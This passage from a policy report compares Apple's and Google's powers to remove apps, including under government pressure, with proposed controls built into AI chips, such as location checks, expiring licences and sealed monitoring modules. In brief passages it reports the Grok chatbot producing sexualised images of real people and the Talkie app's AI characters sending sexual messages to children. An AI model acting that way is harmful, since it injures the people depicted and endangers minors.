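5. If Apple later removes the app from the store, nobody new can download it and existing users get no more updates, but installed copies generally keep working.

Companies can skip Apple's App Store review for apps that only their own employees use. Apple issues them a special certificate, and an iPhone must receive confirmation from Apple before it runs such an app for the first time. If Apple revokes the certificate, the apps stop opening.

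In January 2019, Apple revoked the certificate that Facebook used to distribute in-house apps to its employees. Facebook had also used it to give members of the public, some of them teenagers, an app that collected data from their phones in return for payment. The revocation disabled the apps that Facebook's employees used at work until Apple restored the certificate about a day later. Google lost its own certificate for a few hours after misusing it in a similar way. A chip that needed its licence renewed to keep working would give its supplier the same kind of power, and cutting off a violator would also affect people who had nothing to do with the violation.

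Both companies can also disable or delete ordinary apps on phones that people already own. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, confirmed in 2008 that Apple could disable an installed app remotely, and said he hoped never to do so. Google deleted dozens of malicious apps from users' phones in March 2011.

### Removals and appeals in the stores' own figures

Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected 2.1 million of them, or 23%, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. It later approved 387,087 of the rejected submissions after developers resolved the problems. It also removed 166,899 apps from the store, about twice the 82,509 that MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025) reports for 2024.

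Very few of these removals involved the kind of harm that a safety requirement would target. Fraud and design accounted for 98% of them, and Apple attributes the design removals to a continuing clean-up of outdated apps. It removed 360 apps for sexual content and 377 under its export control terms, and it also closed 333 developer accounts under those terms.

Google Play removed over 2 million apps in 2025, about half as many as in 2024, according to *Google and Apple removed over 2 million apps in 2025* (2026), a summary of the companies' reports by Surfshark, which sells privacy software.

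Developers appealed against 26,305 of Apple's removals in 2025, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6% of that number. Apple says most of the appeals came from developers of fraudulent or illegal apps. That is plausible, but Apple judges the appeals itself, so the low success rate could equally mean that it rarely admits mistakes. European Union law requires platforms to run a complaints system for business users. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists only 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, which took an average of about four days each to process. An AI developer wrongly refused chips would need an answer about that fast, preferably from someone other than the supplier.

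### Removals for governments

Apple removed 2,045 apps in 2025 in response to government demands, about 1.2% of its total removals. It removes such apps only from the store of the country that made the demand.

China used this power early and thoroughly. Its censors block many foreign websites, and people get around the blocks with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route their traffic through a server abroad. In 2017 China began requiring VPN providers to hold a licence. Apple told two American senators that it had removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store that year.

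In October 2019, during mass protests in Hong Kong, Apple removed HKmap.live, an app that showed where the police were. Apple had first rejected the app, then approved it, and reversed itself within days, after a Chinese state newspaper attacked the approval. Apple said people had used the app to ambush officers. No court had ordered the removal. Tsai (2025) notes in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* that iPhone users could still put the map's website on their home screens.

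In September 2021, Apple and Google removed an app created by jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny's movement after Russian officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. The app recommended the candidate with the best chance of beating the ruling party in each district, and the companies removed it on the first day of a parliamentary election.

Apple's removals at the request of Russia's internet regulator then rose from 7 apps in 2022 to 12 in 2023, 171 in 2024 and 1,213 in 2025, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's internet regulator's request in 2025* (2026). About 98 of the 190 apps removed from 2022 to 2024 were VPNs, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026). Apple does not name the apps, but the Russian investigative outlet iStories believes that most of those removed in 2025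 were also VPNs. Google received 801 demands from the same regulator in 2025, though demands are not directly comparable with completed removals.

Novaya Gazeta Europe quotes Apple as saying that if it disobeyed, it might "no longer be able to operate an App Store" in Russia. Apple added that the US government had encouraged it to stay. Profit can't be the whole reason, since Apple had stopped selling devices in Russia in 2022. But a company gains almost nothing by defending one VPN app and risks losing access to the whole country, so a government with jurisdiction can usually win. A chip supplier with a remote off switch would face the same choice in every country where it has staff or sales.

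#### ICEBlock and Eyes Up

ICEBlock let iPhone users report sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American immigration police. On 2 October 2025, Apple removed it and similar apps after the Trump administration contacted the company. Google removed similar apps the same day but said the Justice Department had not approached it first, according to Reuters' *Apple removes ICE tracking apps after pressure by Trump administration* (2025). MacRumors' *ICEBlock Dev Sues Trump Administration* (2025) reports that Apple told the app's developer that information from law enforcement showed a breach of guideline 1.1.1. That guideline forbids "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content", which is a poor fit for a map of sightings. Apple later said it had worried about agents' safety after a fatal shooting at an ICE office in Dallas, and that the administration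 had raised the same concern, according to *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* (Sellers, 2026).

Eyes Up, an app that archives videos of ICE operations, provides better evidence that officials caused a removal. Apple reviewed and approved the app in August 2025, knowing what it was for, but removed it in October. Attorney General Pam Bondi publicly took credit for the removal of such apps. In April 2026 a federal judge in Illinois found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment through "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (Goldman 2026), a law professor's fiercely critical commentary, points out that the judge could not make Apple restore the app.

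The government settled in November 2026 and accepted a permanent ban on such pressure, according to Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). Apple had already denied the developer's appeal. Eyes Up is still available on the web and on Google Play. As in the Backpage case, the developer won against the officials but still had no right to the company's service.

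ICEBlock's own lawsuit was undecided as of mid-November. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*, the government argues that Apple had independent reasons for removing the app and that the developer merely assumes a link between the government and the removal. Congress has pressed Apple from both sides. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) complained in a letter that ICE-tracking apps endanger officers, while the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Expands Investigation into Apple and Google* criticises the companies' "eager compliance" with the administration.

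None of this appears in Apple's figures. Its report lists 39 removals on government demand in the United States in 2025, all of them apps from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Apple evidently counts removals made under a law and omits those made after an informal request, such as a phone call. A chip supplier's published figures could have the same gap unless the rules required the supplier to record informal requests.

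The ByteDance removals followed a 2024 statute that barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The fine was up to $5,000 per user, and TikTok said it had 170 million American users. The theoretical maximum was therefore $850 billion, so large that even a tiny chance of paying it would outweigh the profit from any app. Apple and Google both removed TikTok in January 2025 and restored it in February, after President Trump had postponed enforcement.

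### Apps that undress people

"Nudify" apps use AI to turn a photograph of someone into a fake nude. Apple and Google both ban them, but researchers found them widely available in both stores, with more than $100 million in revenue, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* that Apple removed several in July 2026, after legal action accused it of leaving them up. In October, Apple added apps disguised as photo editors to its written ban, though its rules already covered them in substance.

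A few weeks later, Wired found more than 400 apps that people could use to make sexual deepfakes, according to *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion article by a campaigner at the women's rights group UltraViolet. Even if all of them had been in Apple's store, they would have made up only about one in 5,400 of its apps. Review probably catches many others, but a supplier that inspects every product before release can still miss hundreds.

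Money seems a weak explanation for the failure. The stores take a commission of at most 30% on most sales, so $100 million in revenue would earn them up to $30 million combined. Apple's services business alone brought in about $109 billion in its 2025 financial year. Sherman cites a much larger revenue figure, $3.9 billion, but it counts general-purpose apps such as Grok, whose customers pay for many other things. A more likely reason is that finding hidden features takes effort, and the stores faced few consequences for missing them until prosecutors and senators took an interest.

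Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX), is also built into his social network X. Around the start of 2026, users had it undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. In January Wyden and two other Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove the Grok and X apps until Musk's companies fixed the problem. Apple and Google kept them. X restricted the image tools within days, though regulators in several countries were pressing it at the time. Apple and Google may also have threatened X in private.

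Sherman reports that Grok was still in both stores in December 2026, after the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon had sued SpaceX over Grok's sexualised images. Apple did remove Talkie, a Chinese-developed app for chatting with AI characters. It removed the app worldwide in November after reports that the characters had sent sexual messages to children, although Talkie had 11 million monthly users, according to Sorace (2026), in *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*.

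### Large and small developers

The stores have acted against large developers before, with very uneven speed.

| App | Complaint | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2015 | Secretly identified individual iPhones, against Apple's privacy rules | Apple's chief executive threatened removal in private; Uber stopped |
| Tumblr, 2018 | Images of child sexual abuse | Apple removed it for about four weeks; Tumblr banned adult content |
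| Fortnite, 2020 | Used its own payment system to avoid the stores' commission | Apple and Google removed it within hours |
| Parler, 2021 | Posts inciting violence around the attack on the US Capitol | Both removed it within days; Apple readmitted it after about four months |
| X and Grok, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Both stayed in both stores |
| Talkie, 2026 | Sexual messages to children | Apple removed it worldwide |

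Size alone doesn't protect a developer, since the stores removed Fortnite when it was one of the most popular games in the world. But its maker, Epic Games, had broken a rule that protects the stores' income, and the breach was easy to prove. The complaints against Grok concerned harm to strangers, and its owner is powerful and has other ways to fight back. Like Pornhub, Grok could also remove the offending content and stay in business, which a pure nudify app can't do.

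Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. Small developers also get less chance to negotiate. Uber got a meeting with Tim Cook, while the developer of Eyes Up received a notice citing a guideline that hardly applied to the app. If Apple was slow to act against an app that earns it little, Nvidia would probably be even slower to cut off a developer whose cloud provider buys billions of dollars' worth of chips.

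Parler is the only case in the table in which a cloud company also cut off service. Amazon stopped hosting the network in the same week, which took it offline for about a month. Losing the app stores had only made it harder to reach on a phone.

### How developers and users get around the stores

Changing an app after it passes review is the method closest to what an AI developer might do. Wyden's office says nudify apps commonly do this by adding the forbidden tools in a later update. Epic sent Apple a version of Fortnite with a hidden payment option and later switched it on from its own servers. Uber made its app behave differently near Apple's headquarters so that reviewers there wouldn't notice the tracking. An AI developer can keep training a model after it is tested, so a certificate would have to identify the exact version tested, and somebody would have to check that the developer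 was running that version.

Developers can avoid Apple's app review altogether by misusing business certificates. In February 2019 the news site TechCrunch found a dozen pornography apps and a dozen gambling apps that had reached the public through certificates meant for distributing apps to employees. Other developers distributed pirated versions of popular games in the same way. Apple could revoke each certificate once it learned of the misuse, but it had issued them after checking paperwork, which is easy to fake.

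Removed developers can also come back under another name. Apple closed 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, nearly all for fraud, and removed 279 apps as copycats. These figures count only the accounts and clones that Apple caught. In their letters, the senators ask the stores how well they can identify repeat offenders and break up coordinated networks.

Users can evade a national app ban by opening an account in another country's store, because Apple removes an app only in countries whose governments demanded it. People in China commonly get VPNs this way, and Apple's report doesn't include these cases. Similarly, a company can evade chip restrictions by renting barred chips through a subsidiary abroad.

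On Android, users can install an app from a website. Google has said that it found over 50 times more malicious software from such sources than on Play, a comparison that favours its own store. But few people seem to bother with outside sources when an app is also in the store. Epic offered Fortnite for Android only outside Play from 2018 until April 2020, when it gave in and joined Play, complaining that Google's security warnings put users off. Inconvenience was enough to bring one of the world's most popular games into Google's store, but it would deter a determined buyer of AI chips much less, since such a buyer has engineers to deal with it.

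ICEBlock had no website or Android version. Tsai guessed that people who already had the app could keep using it but couldn't update it or move it to a new phone, so it would gradually fall out of use. Something similar happened to Fortnite in 2020, when iPhone players kept the old version but couldn't join the new season. A chip that loses software support also becomes less useful over time.

### Laws that weaken the stores' control and laws that depend on it

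Epic had broken the payment rule on purpose, and it sued Apple and Google on the day they removed Fortnite. Apple mostly won its case. In 2021 a federal judge in California ruled that Apple could keep rival app stores off the iPhone, but ordered it to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. Apple then charged a fee of up to 27% on those outside payments. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred the fee, and Fortnite returned to American iPhones the next month. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but ruled that Apple could charge some fee.

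An early ruling in the case matters more for chip suppliers. Apple had also threatened to cut Epic off from the tools it needed to maintain Unreal Engine, which many other companies use to build games. The judge let Apple keep Fortnite out of the App Store but stopped it from cutting off those tools, because that would have harmed developers who had no part in the dispute. A chip designer that punished a cloud company for one customer's conduct could expect the same argument on behalf of the company's other customers.

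Google lost to Epic in December 2023, when a jury found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The judge ordered Google to distribute rival app stores through Play for three years and to give them access to its catalogue of apps, but still let it take reasonable security measures against those stores. An appeals court upheld the order in July 2025, and that November Google and Epic proposed a settlement with different terms.

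The European Union's Digital Markets Act regulates very large platforms, which it calls "gatekeepers" because of their position between businesses and consumers, whether or not they prevent misconduct. Since March 2024 it has required Apple to let iPhone users in the EU install apps from other marketplaces and from developers' own websites. Fortnite returned to iPhones in the EU in August 2024 through Epic's own store. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Apple appealed.

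Apple kept part of its control even in Europe, because it still checks and signs apps that other marketplaces distribute. It checks for malicious software and basic misrepresentation but does not apply most of its content rules. In early 2025 Apple publicly objected to a pornography app in a rival marketplace but allowed it. A few months later Apple withdrew its approval from iTorrent, a file-sharing app in the same marketplace, citing sanctions rules. Competition thus ended Apple's power to block apps it finds distasteful but left much of its power to disable apps.

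American states have been moving in the other direction. In March 2025, Utah passed a law that makes app stores establish each user's age, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and tell developers the user's age group. Texas and Louisiana then did the same. Meta, which would otherwise face more pressure to check ages itself, lobbied for such laws. AI developers might also welcome a rule that left the checking to their suppliers.

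A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, days before it was due to start, comparing it to requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door. Texas appealed. The main duties under Utah's law were due to begin in May 2026, and those under Louisiana's in July. At the federal level, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) sent Apple questions in July 2026 about how it enforces age limits on apps.

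These laws work only if most downloads pass through stores where the state can enforce them. The more successful the Digital Markets Act and Epic's lawsuits are, the more downloads will bypass Apple's and Google's stores. Each new store would need its own age checks, and a small one run from abroad might not add them. Google seems to have seen a similar problem with malicious software. In August 2025 it announced plans to require developers to verify their identity before people could install their apps on most Android phones, even from outside Play. The requirement would start in four countries in September 2026. Critics said it would give back to Google much of the control that the courts were taking away.

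California tried to avoid the conflict between competition and safety by putting the duty on the operating system. A law signed in October 2025, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the system to ask for the user's age during device setup and pass an age group to apps from any store. The check is weak because the account holder can enter any age, but competition among stores doesn't undermine it. Lawmakers who want both competition among cloud companies and a safety requirement could likewise put the check in the chip or its firmware, if the chips can perform it reliably.

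## Engineering assessments of controls built into AI chips

Apple can enforce its rules because iPhones run only software that Apple has signed. A chip supplier would need similar functions in its chips to keep such control after delivery. Some of these functions already exist, while others are years away.

Most current proposals go back to two reports published in January 2024, one by RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, and one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. RAND proposed licences that owners must renew to keep a chip working, and limits on which chips can communicate with each other. CNAS called for similar functions. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group that opposes such functions, the CNAS proposal would also have required users to report data about their processing to manufacturers.

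Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 proposed mechanisms into four categories by how close they are to use. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a working prototype or product, and a "near-term" one needs engineering work but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear path to being built. The mechanisms an international treaty would need most, such as meters on the chip and limits enforced in hardware, are the least mature.

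### Attestation

Attestation is a cryptographic proof by a chip of its identity and of the software it is running. It works roughly like this:

1. The chip designer gives each chip its own secret key and keeps a record that lets others recognise signatures made with it.
2. Someone who wants to check the chip sends it a random number, so that the owner can't replay an old answer.
3. The chip signs the number, together with a digital fingerprint of its firmware.
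4. The checker compares the signature with the designer's record and the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware.

Remote attestation can already be deployed: Nvidia sells it as part of confidential computing, and large cloud companies use it to check that nobody has tampered with their customers' work. Someone checking a chip this way learns which chip replied and what firmware it runs, but nothing about the job it is doing. The chip holds the secret key, but its designer decides which keys count as genuine, so everyone who relies on the proof has to trust the designer.

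Researchers with physical access to chips have defeated the hardware protections on them. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary might extract a chip's secret key, which would undermine any location check that depends on it. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

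### Location verification

Satellite positioning works badly for AI chips because the signals often can't get through data centre walls and are fairly easy to fake. The leading alternative estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to reply to a server at a known place (a "landmark"). The reply includes evidence of the chip's identity, so another machine can't easily reply in its place.

No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

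distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip replies in 10 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum covers 3,000 km in that time, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so if the signal went by fibre, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The first limit is safer to enforce because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

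If the landmark is in Singapore, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. Even Hainan, an island in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back.

An owner can slow the reply but can't make it faster than light allows, so tampering with the timing can only make a chip look farther away. If the same chip took 40 milliseconds to reply, the check would place it within 6,000 km, an area that includes Singapore and nearly all of China. Mulligan (2025) notes in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that such a wide area could itself alert regulators.

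A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled, because network congestion also delays replies. The check works best if the owner has to show that the chip is in an allowed place. CNAS (2025) recommends a similar approach, in which chip designers provide software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China.

The check is much harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule China out. Supporters of location checks often give more favourable figures. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that campaigns for the checks, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). A single landmark would need a reply in about half a millisecond to confirm a distance that short with certainty, which is realistic only if the landmark is close to the data centre and the network between them is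 very direct.

Location verification requires no new hardware. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer now at the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, told Mulligan that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips using Google's cloud servers. Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence combines reply times with data from the servers. Location checks can therefore be deployed where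 chip owners cooperate.

Location checks are less useful against owners who don't cooperate, because a smuggled chip can stay offline. Lawful chips may be offline too, since some secure data centres have no outside connection. For these centres, the Chip Security Act, the American bill on location checks, would accept on-site audits. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a different approach, in which neighbouring machines keep checking that the others are still there. This shows only that the machines are together, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

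### What CSET found about location checks

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published the most thorough assessment of location checks, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. *Tracking AI Chips* covers physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically. It judges each method on whether someone could verify the result, how accurate it is, how secure it is against tampering, and whether it can be repeated.

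Only physical inspections and reply timing met all four criteria. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that all the other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. Those methods include satellite positioning and estimating a chip's location from the networks it connects to. Critics and supporters agree on this point, since the Center for Cybersecurity Policy also calls network-based methods easy to fake.

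To compare costs, CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect. Reply timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. The ranking looks robust, although all the scenarios depend on the same model. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

CSET considers the cost of a timing system feasible but "non-trivial", a more cautious view than earlier estimates. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Part of the difference is probably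 that, besides software, CSET's system needs an operator, a record of where each chip is supposed to be, and inspectors. Even the highest server estimate is only about the price of 400 top Nvidia chips.

The effect of a timing check matters more than its cost. The check gives investigators leads and makes smuggling more expensive, but it doesn't stop a chip from working. Feldgoise said nobody can know how much smuggling the added expense would deter. CSET concludes that location checks would improve enforcement, but that their serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

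CSET also recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces American export controls, let companies choose their own method at first and make one mandatory only after a test period. It recommends that a single body track where each chip is supposed to be, even if the chip changes hands several times. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS, rather than the chip designer, run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. A designer that ran the servers would be looking for evidence against its own customers and could lose sales with each diversion it confirmed.

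The same argument applies more strongly to safety requirements, which a designer has even less reason to enforce. A third party would at least not lose sales by enforcing them.

### Licences that expire

A renewable licence lets the supplier stop a chip already in a customer's data centre. The chip has an allowance of computation, and when the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new licence. The owner can load the licence from a file, so the chip doesn't have to be online.

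In licensing, unlike in attestation, the issuer holds the secret key instead of the chip. The issuer signs each licence with it, and every chip holds a public key to check the signature. The issuer could be the chip designer, a government agency or several bodies that have to sign together. A thief who extracts a chip's attestation key can impersonate only that chip, but one who stole the issuer's key could write valid licences for every chip that accepts it. Some designs store the public key in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture, so the supplier would need to include spare keys at manufacture to be able to replace a stolen one.

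The meter is the difficult part. Ansari describes two designs that might work on the chip itself:

- **Many small locks.** Petrie proposes thousands of security blocks spread across the chip, each able to block essential circuits unless it sees a valid licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add at most 400 million to the 80 billion in an H100, or 0.5%. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks, but all of them are physically exposed.
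- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic to other chips. Reusing these counters would be the cheapest option. But Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and firmware can reach them, so Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined opponent.

Ansari classifies on-chip metering as "requires R&D" and cites the CNAS report's estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to fully develop such mechanisms and another 4 years to deploy them widely enough. If companies started in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

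The second stage might go faster. If world computing capacity keeps growing at its current rate, chips made before the new design would make up less than a tenth of it within two years. But 10,000 H100s can pass the European notice threshold in about a month, so even that share would be more than enough for a dangerous training run.

Licences would also make the threat of a cut-off much stronger. In the earlier example, where a developer risked losing only future deliveries, the chance of a cut-off had to exceed 12.5% to make it run its tests. If the supplier could also disable chips worth $2 billion to the developer, a chance of just over 2% would be enough.

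The licence issuer sees how much each chip has computed since its last renewal, but not what it computed. Suppose each allowance is 10²¹ operations, enough to run an H100 for about 29 days at 40% of its rated speed. If 10,000 chips use up their allowances, they have done 10²⁵ operations in total. That total could come from one training run large enough to require notification in Europe, or from thousands of small customers running chatbots.

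Licences could also depend on location. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described a plan by Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who used to design chips, to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Mulligan notes that chips that shut themselves down in the wrong country might need more extensive changes to be secure.

### Limits on linking chips

Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. RAND's "fixed-set" mechanism limits the number or type of other chips each chip can communicate with. In one possible design, the supplier gives each chip a list of approved partners and the chip blocks fast connections to any others, so whoever signs the list controls the size of the set.

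A limit on how many chips can be linked together appeals to exporters because a chip could be powerful on its own but hard to combine into a large training cluster. If the limit were 256 H100s, and they ran at 40% of their rated speed, they would need about three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, while 10,000 chips running at that speed would need a month.

A limit like this doesn't have to report anything, so it raises fewer privacy concerns than a meter, but it also gives a supplier no information about what the chips are doing. Running a finished model often takes only a few chips, so a developer could train a model elsewhere and run it on many small sets. Ansari also lists distributed training, in which separate groups of chips work together over slower connections, among the main threats to controls based on computing power. As these methods improve, limiting chips to a fixed set will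 restrict developers less.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for AI development that includes fixed sets, caps on computation and renewable licences. Some of these mechanisms are not ready, according to the paper, particularly those that need hardware changes. A software version of fixed sets could probably come sooner, but customers with physical control of the machines would have years to look for ways around it.

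### Sealed modules that check agreed rules

The most ambitious proposal puts a second processor between the AI chip and the rest of the machine. Petrie and colleagues call their version a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG). This "guarantee processor" shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitors every instruction and data transfer. It could count computation across many chips without counting the same work twice, and block work that breaks a rule. The rules would be programs, so the parties to an agreement could change them without replacing the hardware.

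The sealed module could observe far more than any other mechanism because all the data passes through it. Whoever can approve changes to its rules therefore has great power over the owner. The parties could require signatures from several governments or companies for each change, so that none of them could add a rule alone. Petrie and colleagues recommend basing the most sensitive part on open-source security designs so that outsiders can inspect it.

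Putting everything in one enclosure makes it easier to protect, but it also means a single failure defeats the whole system. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much checking all the traffic would slow the chip down. The slowdown could decide whether anyone buys such a chip. The module is the closest to speculative of these proposals. Ansari classes FlexHEG with the other meters as needing research and development, and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of mechanisms of this kind.

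Ansari does not think such hardware has to be impossible to break. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency rely on seals that show whether someone has opened a container, and the same standard might be enough for AI chips. It would suit rules for large AI developers because these companies have addresses, employees and shareholders, so evidence of tampering could lead to fines or lost supplies. It would do little to deter smugglers who cannot be found.

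### What a chip could show about safety

Chips can report their identity, their rough location and, if they have a meter, how much they have computed. Enforcing the four sample rules from the start of this report requires different amounts of information beyond this.

| Rule | What a chip could report | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not to this country | Its identity and rough location | Who is using it, perhaps from abroad |
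| Not above this number of chips | The identity of each chip that replies | Rented chips and chips from other suppliers |
| No training run above this size without notice | The amount of computation, with a meter | Which operations belonged to the same run |
| No release before testing | Whether the model carries a valid certificate, with a sealed module | How good the test was, and copies on other hardware |

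Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location is informative only in context. That is a reason to combine location checks with customer records when enforcing rules about who may own chips. Location is nearly irrelevant to a safety requirement, however, because a reckless training run is as dangerous in an approved country as in a barred one.

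The rule about large training runs is a better match. An inspector might compare a developer's reports with what its chips recorded, or use signs of activity outside the chip. Ansari cites software that distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, using data such as power use and network traffic. But if only 100 of 10,000 jobs were AI training and the software was right 95% of the time on both kinds, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so more than four in five alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when developers disguise their training.

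Al Ramiah and colleagues want to limit computation partly because tests can detect only dangers that someone has thought of, while a limit applies before anyone knows what a model can do. They admit that better training methods will make any fixed limit outdated, and suggest lowering it when a new model matches an older one's performance with less computation. The drawback is that a limit would allow a dangerous model that took little computation and block a harmless one that took a lot.

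Hardware could help enforce a testing rule by checking an independent tester's certificate, as a cloud company could. The certificate would contain a digital fingerprint of the exact model tested, and a sealed module could check that a model matched the fingerprint before running it. If the developer trained the model further, it would no longer match. But the developer could still give a certified model new instructions or tools without changing the model, much as Epic switched on a hidden payment option in Fortnite after Apple's review.

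Showing what people use a model for is the hardest task for a chip, because it does the same kind of arithmetic whether a user asks for help with chemistry homework or for instructions to make a nerve agent. A sealed module could in principle read the text, but then the supplier, or whoever controlled the module's rules, could read everyone's conversations. The developer already sees those conversations and can judge them in context, so a rule about uses is far better suited to the developer than to the chip.

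### Backdoors and kill switches

Critics object that attackers could exploit any function that controls or reports on a chip. Nvidia sums up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers could exploit controls built into AI chips. Nvidia sells the same chips to American companies, hospitals and the military, so an attacker who found a flaw in a location check might learn where sensitive systems are. A flaw in a shut-off function could let the attacker disable those systems, and people could die if the systems had no backup. Old chips would keep their flaws for as long as anyone used them. The Center also expects the extra parts and processing to reduce performance somewhat.

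The main precedent for controls built into AI chips is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. The government repeatedly said the chip was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access function. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check needs no remote shut-off and can't monitor the chip's computations. It says the bill's text rules out any requirement for a kill switch. The check would use the secure channels Nvidia already uses to attest its chips, and a chip that failed it would keep running normally. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Mulligan that the check wouldn't even reveal "where exactly the chip is". The Clipper chip, by contrast, was designed to expose private conversations.

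Supporters of location checks have the better argument. The critics' worst scenarios depend on a function that can disable a chip, which a location check does not need because it works by timing the chip's reply. But CAIS Action Fund goes too far in suggesting that using existing channels removes the risk. A firmware update adds code that can contain mistakes, and a database of where advanced chips are would be a valuable target. The third party that CSET wants to run the servers would have to protect that database.

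Chip companies have also disputed that location checks are feasible, with weaker arguments. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster, who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but not in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. But it had already publicly acknowledged that sending limited location data was technically feasible, and it has since required some customers to use a location tool.

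The objection is much harder to answer for renewable licences, because they are designed to shut chips down. Every owner would depend on the licence issuer to stay honest, keep its key safe and remain in business. A hospital in Germany might reasonably refuse to buy a chip that needed a signature from Washington every month.

Designers can reduce the risks from a stolen key or a disabled issuer, but each method weakens enforcement. Requiring several bodies to sign each licence makes a stolen key less dangerous, but any of them could then block a renewal, or the group could deadlock. Longer licences give owners time to recover if an attacker disables the issuer. But a licence for six months of normal use would also let a developer with 10,000 H100s complete about six training runs of 10²⁵ operations before it needed a renewal.

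## Usage limits that hardware makers have imposed on their own products

Renewable licences for AI chips are still proposals, but makers of graphics cards, copiers, drones and farm machinery have already limited what owners could do with equipment they had bought. In February 2021, in the best-documented case, Nvidia slowed some of its consumer graphics cards only when they were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Outside programmers had undone most of the limit a little over fourteen months later.

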